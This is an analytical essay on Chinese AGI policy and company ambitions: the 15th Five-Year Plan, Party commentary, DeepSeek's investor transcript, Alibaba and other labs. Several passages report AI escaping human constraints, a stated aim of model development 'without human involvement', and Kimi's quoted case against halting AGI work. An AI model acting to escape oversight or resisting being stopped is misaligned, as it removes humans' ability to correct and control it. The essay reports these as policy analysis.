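The Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, is the most important document in the record. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes it as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Trivium evidently doesn't count the 2017 research topic.

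The relevant clause in the 15th Five-Year Plan is twelve characters long: 探索通用人工智能发展路径. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a forum post, translates it as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English version from a technical assistance project on Chinese legal reform, has "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese has no word for "actively", and "towards" suggests that general AI doesn't exist yet, while "development paths for" leaves that open.

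The plan's clause on AGI is easy to miss. It comes in the second section of Chapter 12, out of 62 chapters, at the end of a sentence about encouraging work on multimodal AI (models that handle images or sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI and swarms. The planners set no date, budget or target level of ability for AGI.

What surrounds the clause gives a better idea of their priorities:

- **Before it**, the planners ask for breakthroughs in fundamental theory, better model designs and more efficient ways to train and run models.
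- **After it**, they ask for general-purpose and industry-specific models to develop together, with valuable applications driving improvements.
- **In the section on computing power**, they want cheaper computing for small firms. They also want feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which a frontier developer would need.
- **In the next chapter**, they promise to "fully implement" AI Plus and to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications".

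Officials must "accelerate" breakthroughs and "fully implement" AI Plus, but they need only "explore" paths for AGI. They could probably satisfy that weaker instruction by funding a few research projects.

The forum post's author thought the clause was so brief because the planners didn't understand what AGI would mean. One reply offered the simpler explanation that they were writing about general-purpose AI rather than AGI. Another commenter thought the clause would still matter, because priorities in a five-year plan usually influence the criteria for promoting provincial leaders. That is plausible, and Chongqing's plan of July 2026, which includes a 通用人工智能 research institute, may be an early example of a local government responding to the clause.

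### Two readings of the same passages

Johnson treats deployment and frontier research as twin mandates, with AGI as the goal of the research. In his account, deployment brings growth and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs give China technology that foreign governments can't withhold. Sheehan, Trivium and Rinehart think China's leaders value AI mainly for what it can do for other industries. Rinehart puts this most strongly, arguing that China is racing to embed AI throughout its economy and that AGI is an American preoccupation.

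| Passage | If AGI is central | If AI is mainly an enabler | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan's research topic | AGI is a long-term aim | Theory for many uses, beside industrial targets | Unclear |
| Xi's April 2025 session | Tacit endorsement of AGI | Application comes first | Enabler, with frontier research alongside |
| Industry ministry's meeting, June 2025 | AGI enters industrial strategy | General-purpose models for factories | Enabler |
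| AI Plus, August 2025 | "Applied AGI" becomes a benchmark | Agents and devices spread; no mention of AGI | Enabler |
| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | AGI enters the top national plan | A brief mention among measures for industry | AGI as a minor research direction |

The industry ministry's meeting offers the clearest evidence of what officials mean by 通用 ("general"), because they used it there alongside its opposite, calling for coordinated planning of 通用大模型和行业专用大模型, "general large models and industry-specific large models". A general model in this sense is one that doesn't specialise, like an ordinary chatbot. The wording doesn't support Johnson's conclusion from the meeting that AGI had become part of "the operating system of national industrial strategy".

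Much of his argument also treats "general", "frontier" or "agent" as another word for AGI. His remaining evidence is BIGAI, Beijing's search for new paths and a centre for AGI software that the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened in 2024. The Five-Year Plan, which came out after his paper, adds to this evidence. Together, these show that parts of the state support AGI research, but not that AGI is a "top-priority project".

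His claim that Beijing doesn't see frontier research and deployment as alternatives is better supported, because the Five-Year Plan calls for both in consecutive chapters. An analyst who reads "application-oriented" as indifference to the frontier is also mistaken.

Rinehart's evidence that Chinese politicians thought AGI was distant is also out of date. He wrote in May 2025, but the evidence came from delegates who spoke in early 2024, before DeepSeek released R1. Delegates have little influence over AI policy. Ten months after his article, the planners put 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") in the Five-Year Plan.

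Party publications have continued to present AI as a tool. In June 2026 the Party magazine *Red Flag Manuscript* printed *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (Yang, 2026), an essay by Yang Jianlei, one of three experts it had invited to write about AI. Yang starts from the Five-Year Plan's passage on AI Plus and argues that people really want AI to be a technical system that extends human abilities, not another 心智 ("mind"). He calls AI a general-purpose technology and a new "production tool", and warns that mystifying it could lead to strategic misjudgement.

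Yang still wants China to lead in AI. He complains that the country has grown used to "follow-style innovation", in which Chinese engineers improve on ideas that mostly come from the West. He also hopes that working on the practical problems of Chinese industry will lead researchers to a cheaper approach than the Western one of using ever more computing power and electricity. Wanting China to lead in AI therefore does not necessarily mean wanting to build a machine that thinks like a person.

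Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, has described the rivalry itself in similar terms. At a conference in January 2026, he called it a marathon with a blurred finish line, as Ma (2026) reported in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*. He expects the country that spreads AI most efficiently to win, whoever makes the breakthroughs. Such a contest isn't a race by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition. However, Yang and Wu are experts and don't speak for the leadership.

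### What leaders expected from AI in 2026

Leaders can say little about AGI and still expect AI to change the world. At his first formal meeting of 2026 with ministers and provincial officials, Xi ranked AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet as an epoch-making technology, according to the commentator Zhao Minglan. Zhao's account comes from a blog, which is a weak source for a leader's words, but the comparison fits the official habit of presenting AI as a foundation for industry. The comparison implies a very large change, but someone could make it without expecting AGI, since steam engines and power stations did not design their own successors.

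In May 2026 the head of a government telecommunications research institute repeated Xi's message in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, Yu (2026) recalled that Xi had twice led Politburo sessions on AI and had called its faster development a strategic question for China. Both Xi's comparison and Yu's article favour faster development of AI in general rather than AGI specifically.

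On 17 July 2026, the day China's World AI Conference opened, Caixin (2026) reported that Xi had called on countries to build "just and reasonable" (公正合理) global governance of AI together. He had made a similar appeal in April 2025, when he said AI could become an "international public good". In a speech in July 2026, he also opposed stretching the concept of national security, a complaint that Beijing often makes about American technology controls. As the Party's general secretary, Xi has far more authority than anyone else in this record, but these remarks concern who writes the rules and who gets access to the technology. They don't call for faster or slower work on frontier models, and they don't show whether Xi expects AGI soon or has thought about it at all.

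Chen Yixin, who runs China's main intelligence agency as minister of state security, published an article on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine of the country's internet regulator. According to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV, he called AI a main battlefield of global technological competition. He also called it a "new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers", as translated in TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'*.

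Chen clearly thinks current AI is powerful. In the fuller summary in VOV's *Bộ trưởng An ninh Trung Quốc*, he names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of American models that make cyberattacks cheaper and easier. He also argues that AI moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. He worries about hostile propaganda, attacks on infrastructure, spying, leaks, foreign monopolies and the misuse of data, but VOV's summary doesn't mention AI escaping human control. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) likewise concludes that he sees AI mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty and foreign threats.

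His position gives the article weight, though a spy chief has professional reasons to emphasize foreign threats, and other agencies run industrial policy. The article also fits wider anxieties in the Party. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) argues that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control.

Chen asks China neither to speed up nor to pause. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presents his article as a call for a system of risk controls to ensure AI's "healthy and orderly development". In the commentary *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, the translator David Cowhig (2026) adds that China still plans to advance on every front in AI despite these concerns. If anything, Chen gives others a reason not to fall behind by calling AI a battlefield. His article therefore comes closer to the language of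 racing than most official texts, but he is worried about what American models can already do. VOV reports no prediction from him about when anyone will reach AGI.

In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi* published an article on global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a digest of the article on the journal's website, includes Qing's warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, which could even threaten human survival.

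智能爆发 may not mean "intelligence explosion", which in English refers to runaway recursive self-improvement. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a blog post about the article, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that some Chinese readers prefer the looser "intelligence burst", which could refer to any period of rapid progress. The stronger translation seems better here because Qing also writes that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution and that older assessment methods can't predict the limits of their abilities. Even if the weaker translation is right, Qing warns of AI with its own goals and a threat to human survival, which someone who thought of AI only as a production tool would not do.

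Sheehan, whom the blog post quotes, calls this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi*'s editors would be unlikely to print such a claim if the leadership found it unacceptable. But Qing Yuan is not a Politburo member, and some readers treat the article as the journal's own view rather than a sign of a policy change. Yang's essay on AI as a tool had appeared in another Party publication only five months earlier. The Party may have changed its position, or it may allow its writers to disagree on the subject.

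Qing proposes international governance and doesn't ask anyone to slow down. One of Qing's main complaints is that a few rich countries hold 87% of large models while most developing countries are shut out, and fixing that would mean more AI development in more places. The article is good evidence that people near the top of the Party's publishing system take very powerful AI seriously, but it is not evidence that they want to reach it first or stop others from reaching it.

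It is harder to tell how much of this Xi believes. He met Donald Trump at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, a few days after the article appeared. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

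## What is DeepSeek trying to build?

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has spoken much more plainly about AGI than anyone in the Chinese leadership. He has called it his company's goal since at least 2024, and he has put about 20 billion yuan of his own money toward it.

Liang and two university classmates started trading during the global financial crisis and later founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. In 2023 he launched DeepSeek as an offshoot of the fund's AI research unit, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). High-Flyer paid all of DeepSeek's costs and had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, a stock only China's technology giants could match at the time.

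In July 2024 Liang gave a rare interview to Yu, a journalist at the Chinese outlet Waves. Most Chinese companies were then building products on the design of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Liang said this made sense for companies that wanted to build applications, but DeepSeek was aiming for AGI, so it had to find designs that got more ability out of limited resources. He estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He said weaker model design and training methods doubled the requirement, and less efficient use of data doubled it again.

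He told Yu that AGI could take two, five or ten years. He had no plans to raise money, which he said had never been DeepSeek's problem. The problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips". He also disliked being a follower. He said the real gap between Chinese and American AI was between imitation and originality, rather than the year or two people often cited, and that China would always follow unless somebody closed it.

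### How far to trust the transcript

The fullest account of Liang's plans is a transcript that neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed. It appears to record an online meeting of almost four hours on 20 May 2026 between Liang and investors in the company's first outside funding round. The text spread across the Chinese internet in late July. Gelonghui, a Chinese investment website, hosts a full version in Chinese, and The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, translated some of the questions and answers into English.

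Speech-to-text software evidently garbled several names in the transcript. One investor asks about catching up with coding agents at the "Office" and "MIS" levels, which probably means Anthropic's models Opus and Mythos. The Low Down takes "MIS" to mean DeepSeek's own training software, but Liang calls "Office" a fairly certain target and "MIS" only a hope, which would be an odd way to talk about software he already has.

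Another apparent error could mislead readers more. In the English version, Liang tells an investor that "general intelligence" will be easy once AI can learn continually, and that building it by hand would be tiring and labour-intensive. Earlier in the meeting, he says almost the same thing about embodied AI, meaning robots. The later passage probably has the wrong term, so it is poor evidence of what he expects from AGI.

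The substance of the transcript still looks genuine. Two days after the meeting, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported Liang's main message to investors. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who described the same message in June. ChainCatcher mentions an investor who spent ten minutes introducing himself and asking three long questions, and the transcript includes someone very like him. Liang's statement that DeepSeek makes about six times its costs also fits the 545% profit margin that, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the company published in February 2025.

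A careful forger could have included all of this, but DeepSeek's reaction is harder to explain if the text is fake. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that the company suspended its second funding round, partly because the posts had frustrated Liang. DeepSeek could have told the reporters that the transcript was forged, but it did not respond to their questions about it.

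Liang's numbers are less reliable than the general argument. In a single answer, he puts DeepSeek's lag behind America at 12 months, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, and finally rounds it to two years.

### The roadmap to AGI

Liang describes progress in AI as a staircase in which each step depends on the ones below:

1. **Language models**, which predict text.
2. **Chain of thought**, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers. He calls this the step of 2025.
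3. **Agents**, the step of 2026.
4. **Continual learning**, in which a model keeps learning from experience after its training.
5. **Self-iteration**, his term for recursive self-improvement.
6. **Embodied AI**, including robots that do housework and look after old people.

Continual learning is the next obstacle. Liang thinks today's AI already outperforms people when given complete instructions and background, but nobody can provide those for an ordinary job. After two months getting to know a company, a new employee can fetch "Xiao Wang" when the boss asks for him, while an AI would need to be told who Wang is, what he does and where he sits. DeepSeek has promising ideas for fixing this, but Liang says none of them works yet, and he believes nobody else has a method either.

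He compares the search to a lucky dip, which anyone can try. The search takes many people thinking about the problem but very few chips. If he is right, export controls will slow this part of DeepSeek's programme less than any other, at least until somebody has an idea that needs testing at scale.

Until then, DeepSeek chooses what to build partly by asking how much it will help with the next model. Liang told investors that the first aim of a new model is to be useful to DeepSeek's own staff, because that is the fastest way to AGI. The models can't yet do research alone, he said, but they already help the people who do it. This is one reason DeepSeek puts coding agents ahead of agents for finance or medicine. TechNode notes that coding agents could improve DeepSeek's research as well as its products.

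By the same reasoning, robots come last. Building them now would take a lot of data and labour, whereas a self-improving AI could do most of the work later. Liang also refuses to work on video generation, which he calls a good business that has little to do with intelligence.

He doesn't expect AGI to arrive on a particular day. In The Low Down's translation, he says the process "has no critical point, but it is non-linear". AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, so progress can accelerate without a sudden jump. When an investor asked how long AGI would take, he gave no date but said AGI would at least have to learn continually. Leaving robots aside, he hopes AGI will be able to build the next version of the model. This is narrower than the usual idea of AGI, though he thinks a model that can learn continually could do everything people can.

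Revenue is secondary for Liang, but he doesn't ignore it. He calls DeepSeek's consumer and business customers by-products of its work on AGI, and says the company once considered whether to stop maintaining its consumer chatbot. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of new hardware in about ten months. Liang thought sales to businesses could reach hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026. He said that if the technology stopped improving, DeepSeek could survive by focusing entirely on selling access to its models.

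### Chips and data

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them only a month or two old, and that more were on the way. That total is surprisingly low, because ChinaTalk's introduction to the 2024 interview cites a guess by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000. Either Patel guessed much too high or Liang left something out.

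Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, which Liang considers equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B-series. China's large internet companies were getting roughly ten times as many. He said those companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could buy some "noncompliant" chips, presumably ones covered by the export controls. He was buying from Huawei mainly to help it improve the software that developers need to use its chips.

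He attributes nearly every difference between DeepSeek and its American rivals to computing power. He believes the largest American models activate about 800 billion parameters for each piece of text, and Chinese ones a few tens of billions. Training a model of the American size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's, not counting the research beforehand. DeepSeek couldn't afford that even if it spent all the money from its first funding round. Its next step is a model that activates about 150 billion parameters, which it might start training at the end of 2026.

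Data labelling, in which people write or grade examples for a model to learn from, is the bottleneck that receives less attention. Liang says half of his core researchers now label data. Expert labelling costs as much in China as in America, and American companies began earlier. He is inconsistent about whether money would help. At one point he says DeepSeek can't afford to label as much as the Americans do, but later he says the work mainly needs time and Chinese companies should be doing it fairly well within a year.

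He worries less about hiring than about keeping the people he has. He told investors that a stable team was DeepSeek's only essential interest. If everyone stayed, he said, they would certainly achieve AGI, and other setbacks might delay them by a year.

### Who paid for it

DeepSeek took no outside money for its first three years. GZERO Media, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Tencent and Alibaba were among those that had tried to invest, and that Liang feared outside money might change his policy of giving the models away.

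He changed his mind in spring 2026. TMTPost expected the state's semiconductor fund, known as the "Big Fund", to be one of the lead investors, but Liang took the lead himself. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, named the other top backers as Tencent and the battery maker CATL. A list translated by Sinocism (2026) breaks down most of the 50 billion yuan:

| Investor | Billion yuan |
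|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 |
| Tencent | 10 |
| CATL | 5 |
| NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital | 3 each |
| National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund | 1 |

A state fund invested, but it supplied only about 2% of the money. That would have bought roughly 0.25% of the company at the valuation Sinocism gives.

State money played a larger part in the second round. DeepSeek resumed the round after the summer's pause and raised about 100 billion yuan. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator*, the new shareholders include the state-owned telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom, and the chipmakers SMIC and CXMT. Liang kept 67.4% of the company, so the other shareholders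 together should not be able to outvote him.

### Is DeepSeek racing?

Of the three marks of racing, DeepSeek shows concentration most clearly. Liang gives up products and easy revenue to work on AGI. He told investors he would gladly spend all their money on chips within six months and pay above the normal price, but doubted he could find enough to buy.

He is much less concerned with being first. He thinks DeepSeek could beat the Americans in a few chosen areas, but calls overtaking them in every area unrealistic while they have so much more computing power. He expects China to produce the most AI and sell it most cheaply, as it does with many other goods. ChinaTalk calls this role a "token factory", because tokens are the units of text that AI companies charge for.

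Liang also publishes DeepSeek's models and says he is willing to help competitors such as Alibaba reproduce them. A company that wanted a decisive lead would keep its best work secret. He doesn't seem to believe that anyone can get such a lead, and he describes no point at which one company would have won the race. He expects the leading models to end up differing mainly in cost, timing and user experience, and he thinks a company that tries to keep most of the profit will lose to one that accepts less.

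He also "doesn't sound like he is racing against time", according to ChinaTalk. Staff rarely work overtime, and he wants assigned tasks to fill no more than half their time so that they can explore their own ideas.

The best evidence of urgency comes from outside the transcript. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising* that Mythos drove Liang to seek outside money after years of doing without it. A company racing toward AGI would react much the same way to a rival's progress. Liang gives investors a different reason to welcome the round, saying that employees now hold valuable share options and are less likely to leave. Both accounts could be true, since a company that had just seen a rival pull ahead would worry more about losing its researchers.

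One could also argue that DeepSeek's whole programme is a race, despite Liang's manner. If AI speeds up AI research, a laboratory that starts using it this way a few months before its rivals may see its lead grow. Its best strategy would then be to make models that help its own researchers, start with coding, leave robots for later and buy every chip it can. DeepSeek is doing all of this. Its short working hours are weak evidence against a race, because Liang defends them as the way to get good research. A company short of chips might even see continual learning as its best chance to overtake its rivals, since working out how to achieve it depends more on ideas than on chips.

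This fits what DeepSeek does, but it requires Liang to believe that an early start would bring a lasting advantage. In the transcript, he expects the self-improving stage to be long and gradual, and he says DeepSeek will probably publish even its strongest models. If DeepSeek started withholding a model that was speeding up its research, the case that it is racing would be much stronger.

For now, DeepSeek looks more like a company with an ambition than one in a race. It trails American companies on today's models, but it isn't simply a fast follower, because nobody has solved continual learning and so it has no leader to copy on that problem. It could keep working on it even if the American companies stopped. ChinaTalk points out that the dangers of AGI never came up in four hours of discussion. Liang may worry about them in private, but nothing in the transcript suggests that he would stop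 voluntarily. Whether he would stop matters more to the four-step argument than whether he is hurrying.

### What DeepSeek reveals about the state

When an investor compared DeepSeek with Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T, Liang replied that DeepSeek had to make money because "the government won't give me a single cent". His reply suggested that the state had no part in the company. If that were true, his ambitions would be little evidence of Beijing's.

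ChinaTalk warns against taking this literally and thinks Liang wanted to reassure investors that he would manage their money carefully. The statement stopped being literally true within weeks, when the national AI fund bought shares in DeepSeek. But the fund's contribution was tiny compared with Liang's, and High-Flyer had paid for the models that made DeepSeek famous. Before the fund invested, the state does not appear to have been financing an AGI project at DeepSeek.

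But officials can control a company without financing it, and Liang's majority stake would not protect him if the Party told him to stop or speed up. Officials decide which chatbots may reach the public, and they took a close interest in Liang once DeepSeek became famous. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a reprinted news report, describes a symposium of officials, academics and heads of state-owned companies where he gave his views on government policy. NDTV mentions his appearance at a high-profile meeting with Xi. Journalists have also reported limits on foreign travel by DeepSeek's staff. If officials ordered those limits, that shows more control over the company than a small shareholding does.

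All of this suggests that Beijing values DeepSeek and wants to keep its researchers in China, but it doesn't show that Beijing wants AGI. DeepSeek's cheap open models are very useful for AI Plus, so a government that cared only about diffusion would also have good reason to protect the company.

Huawei's allocation of chips is more revealing. By Liang's account, the internet giants, which have hundreds of millions of users, got far more chips than DeepSeek. If the leadership were relying on DeepSeek to reach AGI soon, the most helpful thing it could do would be to send DeepSeek a large share of the best Chinese chips. This evidence is not conclusive, because Liang doesn't say whether officials influenced Huawei's decision, and he thinks the other companies needed the chips more.

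The second funding round is the best evidence that the state's position may be shifting. Liang's intention to put AGI ahead of revenue was already public when the new state-owned shareholders invested, so parts of the Chinese state are now willing to fund that goal on terms that leave him in charge. These shareholders could also have ordinary commercial motives, since telecoms companies rent out computing power and chipmakers want customers.

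## Do the other Chinese AI companies want AGI too?

Several of China's other leading AI developers also talk about AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has predicted superintelligence. But the people who run these companies have less freedom to put AGI ahead of revenue than Liang Wenfeng, who can do so because he owns about two-thirds of DeepSeek. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have huge existing businesses to run, while Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax are younger companies that depend largely on investors' money.

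### Alibaba's speech on superintelligence

Alibaba's CEO, Eddie Wu, said AGI "now appears inevitable" in a keynote speech at the company's annual cloud-computing conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025, according to the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025). He expected AI to then develop into artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would surpass human thinking and improve itself. ChinaTalk (2025) called this the first time a major Chinese technology company had "seriously evangelized" the idea.

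Wu described three stages. In the first, models learn from humans, mostly through text. In the second, which he said was the current stage, they use tools and write software to carry out tasks that people set. In the third, they improve themselves.

Wu thought AI needed two more things to reach the last stage. The first was raw data from the physical world, because today's models learn mainly from what people have written about it. A carmaker's chief executive, for example, plans next year's car from surveys and meetings, but an AI with all the data from the cars themselves might design a better one. The second was the ability for models to build their own training systems and upgrade their own designs. He gave no date for this turning point, which he called a "singularity", but he said technology would then advance faster than people can imagine.

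Accounts differ on whether Wu made artificial superintelligence (ASI) Alibaba's own goal. *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争* (Li, 2025), a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, called it the company's 终极目标 ("ultimate goal"). In the transcript, Wu hopes Alibaba's investment will help to "welcome the era of ASI", but he never says Alibaba intends to build it. He promises the company will be a "full-stack AI service provider", supplying everything from chips to finished models. Alibaba (2025) opened its account of the conference with its spending plans, which started at 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for AI infrastructure.

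The prediction also suits Alibaba's business of renting out computers, since customers who believe it will expect to need many more of them. Wu thought the world might end up with only five or six "super AI clouds", and he evidently wanted Alibaba to own one. He was describing a market with several large suppliers, rather than the single winner that believers in a decisive strategic advantage expect.

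Wu may have started using "AGI" more loosely soon afterwards. In November 2025, Zhang (2025) summarised another of Wu's speeches as describing "intelligent emergence", then AGI, then ASI. AGI here takes the place of tool use, the stage Wu had earlier said the industry had already reached. If the summary is accurate, Wu was now using "AGI" to describe something Alibaba already sold.

Alibaba funds most of this from e-commerce. In the quarter to September 2026, its e-commerce group had adjusted earnings of 38.85 billion yuan, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings*. The whole company earned only 32.6 billion yuan on the same measure (Alibaba, 2026), because losses elsewhere outweighed its cloud profits. AI product revenue was 17.9 billion yuan, about 7% of the total, but it has more than doubled year on year for 13 quarters in a row.

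Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan on equipment and buildings in the same quarter, 60% more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. The original plan works out to an average of about 32 billion a quarter. Alibaba was training its next model, Qwen 4, by September. But the spending also covers data centres that serve customers, and the published figures don't separate out frontier training.

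Alibaba's investors were unhappy. Its shares had fallen by about 40% since the start of the year, and it was spending more cash than it took in. Its chief financial officer promised "disciplined investments" in AI that would take returns into account, and said the company was aiming for positive free cash flow. After that promise, shareholders will expect AI to pay for itself, regardless of Wu's views on superintelligence.

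### The other five

Tencent, which makes most of its money from games, advertising and payments, was spending much less than Alibaba in late 2025. Its capital expenditure was about $1.8 billion in one quarter, according to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba’s AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit*, while Alibaba's three-year plan averages about $4.4 billion a quarter. In January 2026, Yao Shunyu, a leading Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said Tencent would think about how to give its users more value and make its own staff more productive, according to ChinaTalk's translated transcript, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. He didn't name AGI as Tencent's goal.

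ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, earns most of its revenue from advertising and runs Doubao, the most widely used chatbot in China. Some of its researchers helped write a roadmap for self-improving AI in September 2026. A research paper doesn't commit ByteDance's management to anything, so it is weaker evidence of the company's goals than a chief executive's speech.

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University in 2019 and serves mainly state customers. Its co-founder Tang Jie says AGI "requires long-term investment and sustained effort". In 2019 his laboratory was doing well internationally in two other branches of AI, but he stopped work on both and moved everyone to large models to pursue AGI.

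Zhipu has also said more than the others about where its money will go. Semafor reported that Zhipu would use the proceeds of a share listing in mainland China to pursue AGI. In September 2026 the company assigned about 60% (just under $3 billion) of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising to its next models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*.

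Chorzempa said in his interview with Thompson that Moonshot AI, which sells subscriptions and access to its Kimi models, gives its goal as "AGI and globalization". In a talk in January 2026, its founder, Yang Zhilin, explained why he wouldn't stop by quoting a conversation with Kimi. The reason given there was that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that people could not let fear halt progress. This is more useful than another promise to reach AGI for judging whether a Chinese company would carry on after an American pause, because it addresses stopping directly.

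MiniMax sells AI apps and access to its models. It says it wants AI models to take over the development of their own successors, from preparing data to training and evaluation, "without human involvement".

### The odds at AGI-Next

Yao and Yang were speaking at AGI-Next, a conference that Zhipu and Tsinghua held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Tang and Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, also gave talks. DeepSeek did not attend. Tang, Lin and Yao then joined a panel with Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

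The moderator asked each of them how likely it was that a Chinese team would be the world's most advanced AI company in three to five years. Lin called it a dangerous question and at first said only that the probability wasn't very large. When pressed for a number, he said 20%, which he called "already very optimistic". Yao thought the probability was "actually quite high". Tang and Yang Qiang gave no odds but were hopeful.

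Lin's main reason for doubt was chips. He thought American companies might have 10 to 100 times as much computing power and were devoting a huge amount of it to next-generation research. At Alibaba, meeting commitments to customers already took up most of the company's computing power. Cloud customers want many kinds of model, and phone makers once asked Lin's team for one between two sizes it already had. A company in this position can sincerely want AGI and still use most of its computing power for other things.

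The speakers also blamed a reluctance to take risks. Yao said Chinese researchers readily take on a hard problem once someone has shown it can be solved, and usually solve it within months. They are much less willing to work on long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether a solution exists. Lin said rich Americans had invested in early electric cars that leaked and even killed people, while rich Chinese people preferred safe investments. He and Tang thought younger researchers were bolder.

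Yao's optimism depends partly on a breakthrough in lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. He also wants Chinese firms to pay more for business software or Chinese developers to win customers abroad. When the moderator asked which company was most likely to lead the next big change in how AI works, Yao said OpenAI. His case for China rests on its record of quickly copying discoveries and improving on them, as it did with electric cars. That record supports the idea that China could overtake the leader in business, but it is weak evidence about who will reach AGI first.

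Tang also said that Chinese developers enjoy their success with open models, but that the gap with America "might still be widening" because most American models are closed. A company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to volunteer this, so his remarks about AGI deserve somewhat more trust than a typical sales pitch.

### What the companies mean by self-improvement

During 2026 more of these companies began to talk about recursive self-improvement. AI that helps researchers is easy to confuse with AI that does their job, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes them by whether the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. In the strong form of recursive self-improvement, AI systems also do much of the work of proposing, testing and adopting changes, with little human direction. A rising share of AI-written code doesn't show that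 either condition has been met.

MiniMax's M2.7 model is the most detailed Chinese example. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*, the company says the model handles 30 to 50% of the daily workflow of one of its research teams. M2.7 reads papers, tracks experiments, finds bugs and fixes code, while people make the critical decisions.

In one experiment, MiniMax let M2.7 improve a model's coding performance over more than 100 rounds. In each round, M2.7 analyzed the failures, planned a change, edited the code, tested the result and decided whether to keep the change. Performance rose by 30% on MiniMax's own tests.

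The model did more than automatic typing, because it chose which changes to try, but MiniMax's researchers set the goals and guidelines. This kind of loop works well when a program can score every attempt, which isn't possible in much of AI development. The 30% figure also comes from MiniMax, which sells the model. In 22 machine-learning competitions, M2.7 won medals in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 76% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. MiniMax was following the leaders here too, since OpenAI had recently made similar claims about using a model to help build itself.

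Tuning software to run faster on particular chips also suits AI, because engineers can measure the speed before and after. For a company short of chips, any gain means more experiments with the same hardware. Wu's description of self-learning includes work like this, since he expects models to build their own training infrastructure. An AI that directed research would also have to choose which ideas get a month on a scarce cluster, which is much harder to automate because nobody finds out quickly whether the choice was good.

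*The Last AI Built by Humans*, which ByteDance researchers helped write, is a roadmap for getting from the easier tasks to the harder ones. Its 35 authors include researchers from Tsinghua and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). The paper describes five levels. At the lowest, AI carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed. It then begins to choose how to upgrade itself. At later levels, it decides what information or experience it needs and adapts after its release. At the fifth level (L5), it keeps improving the methods by which AI improves.

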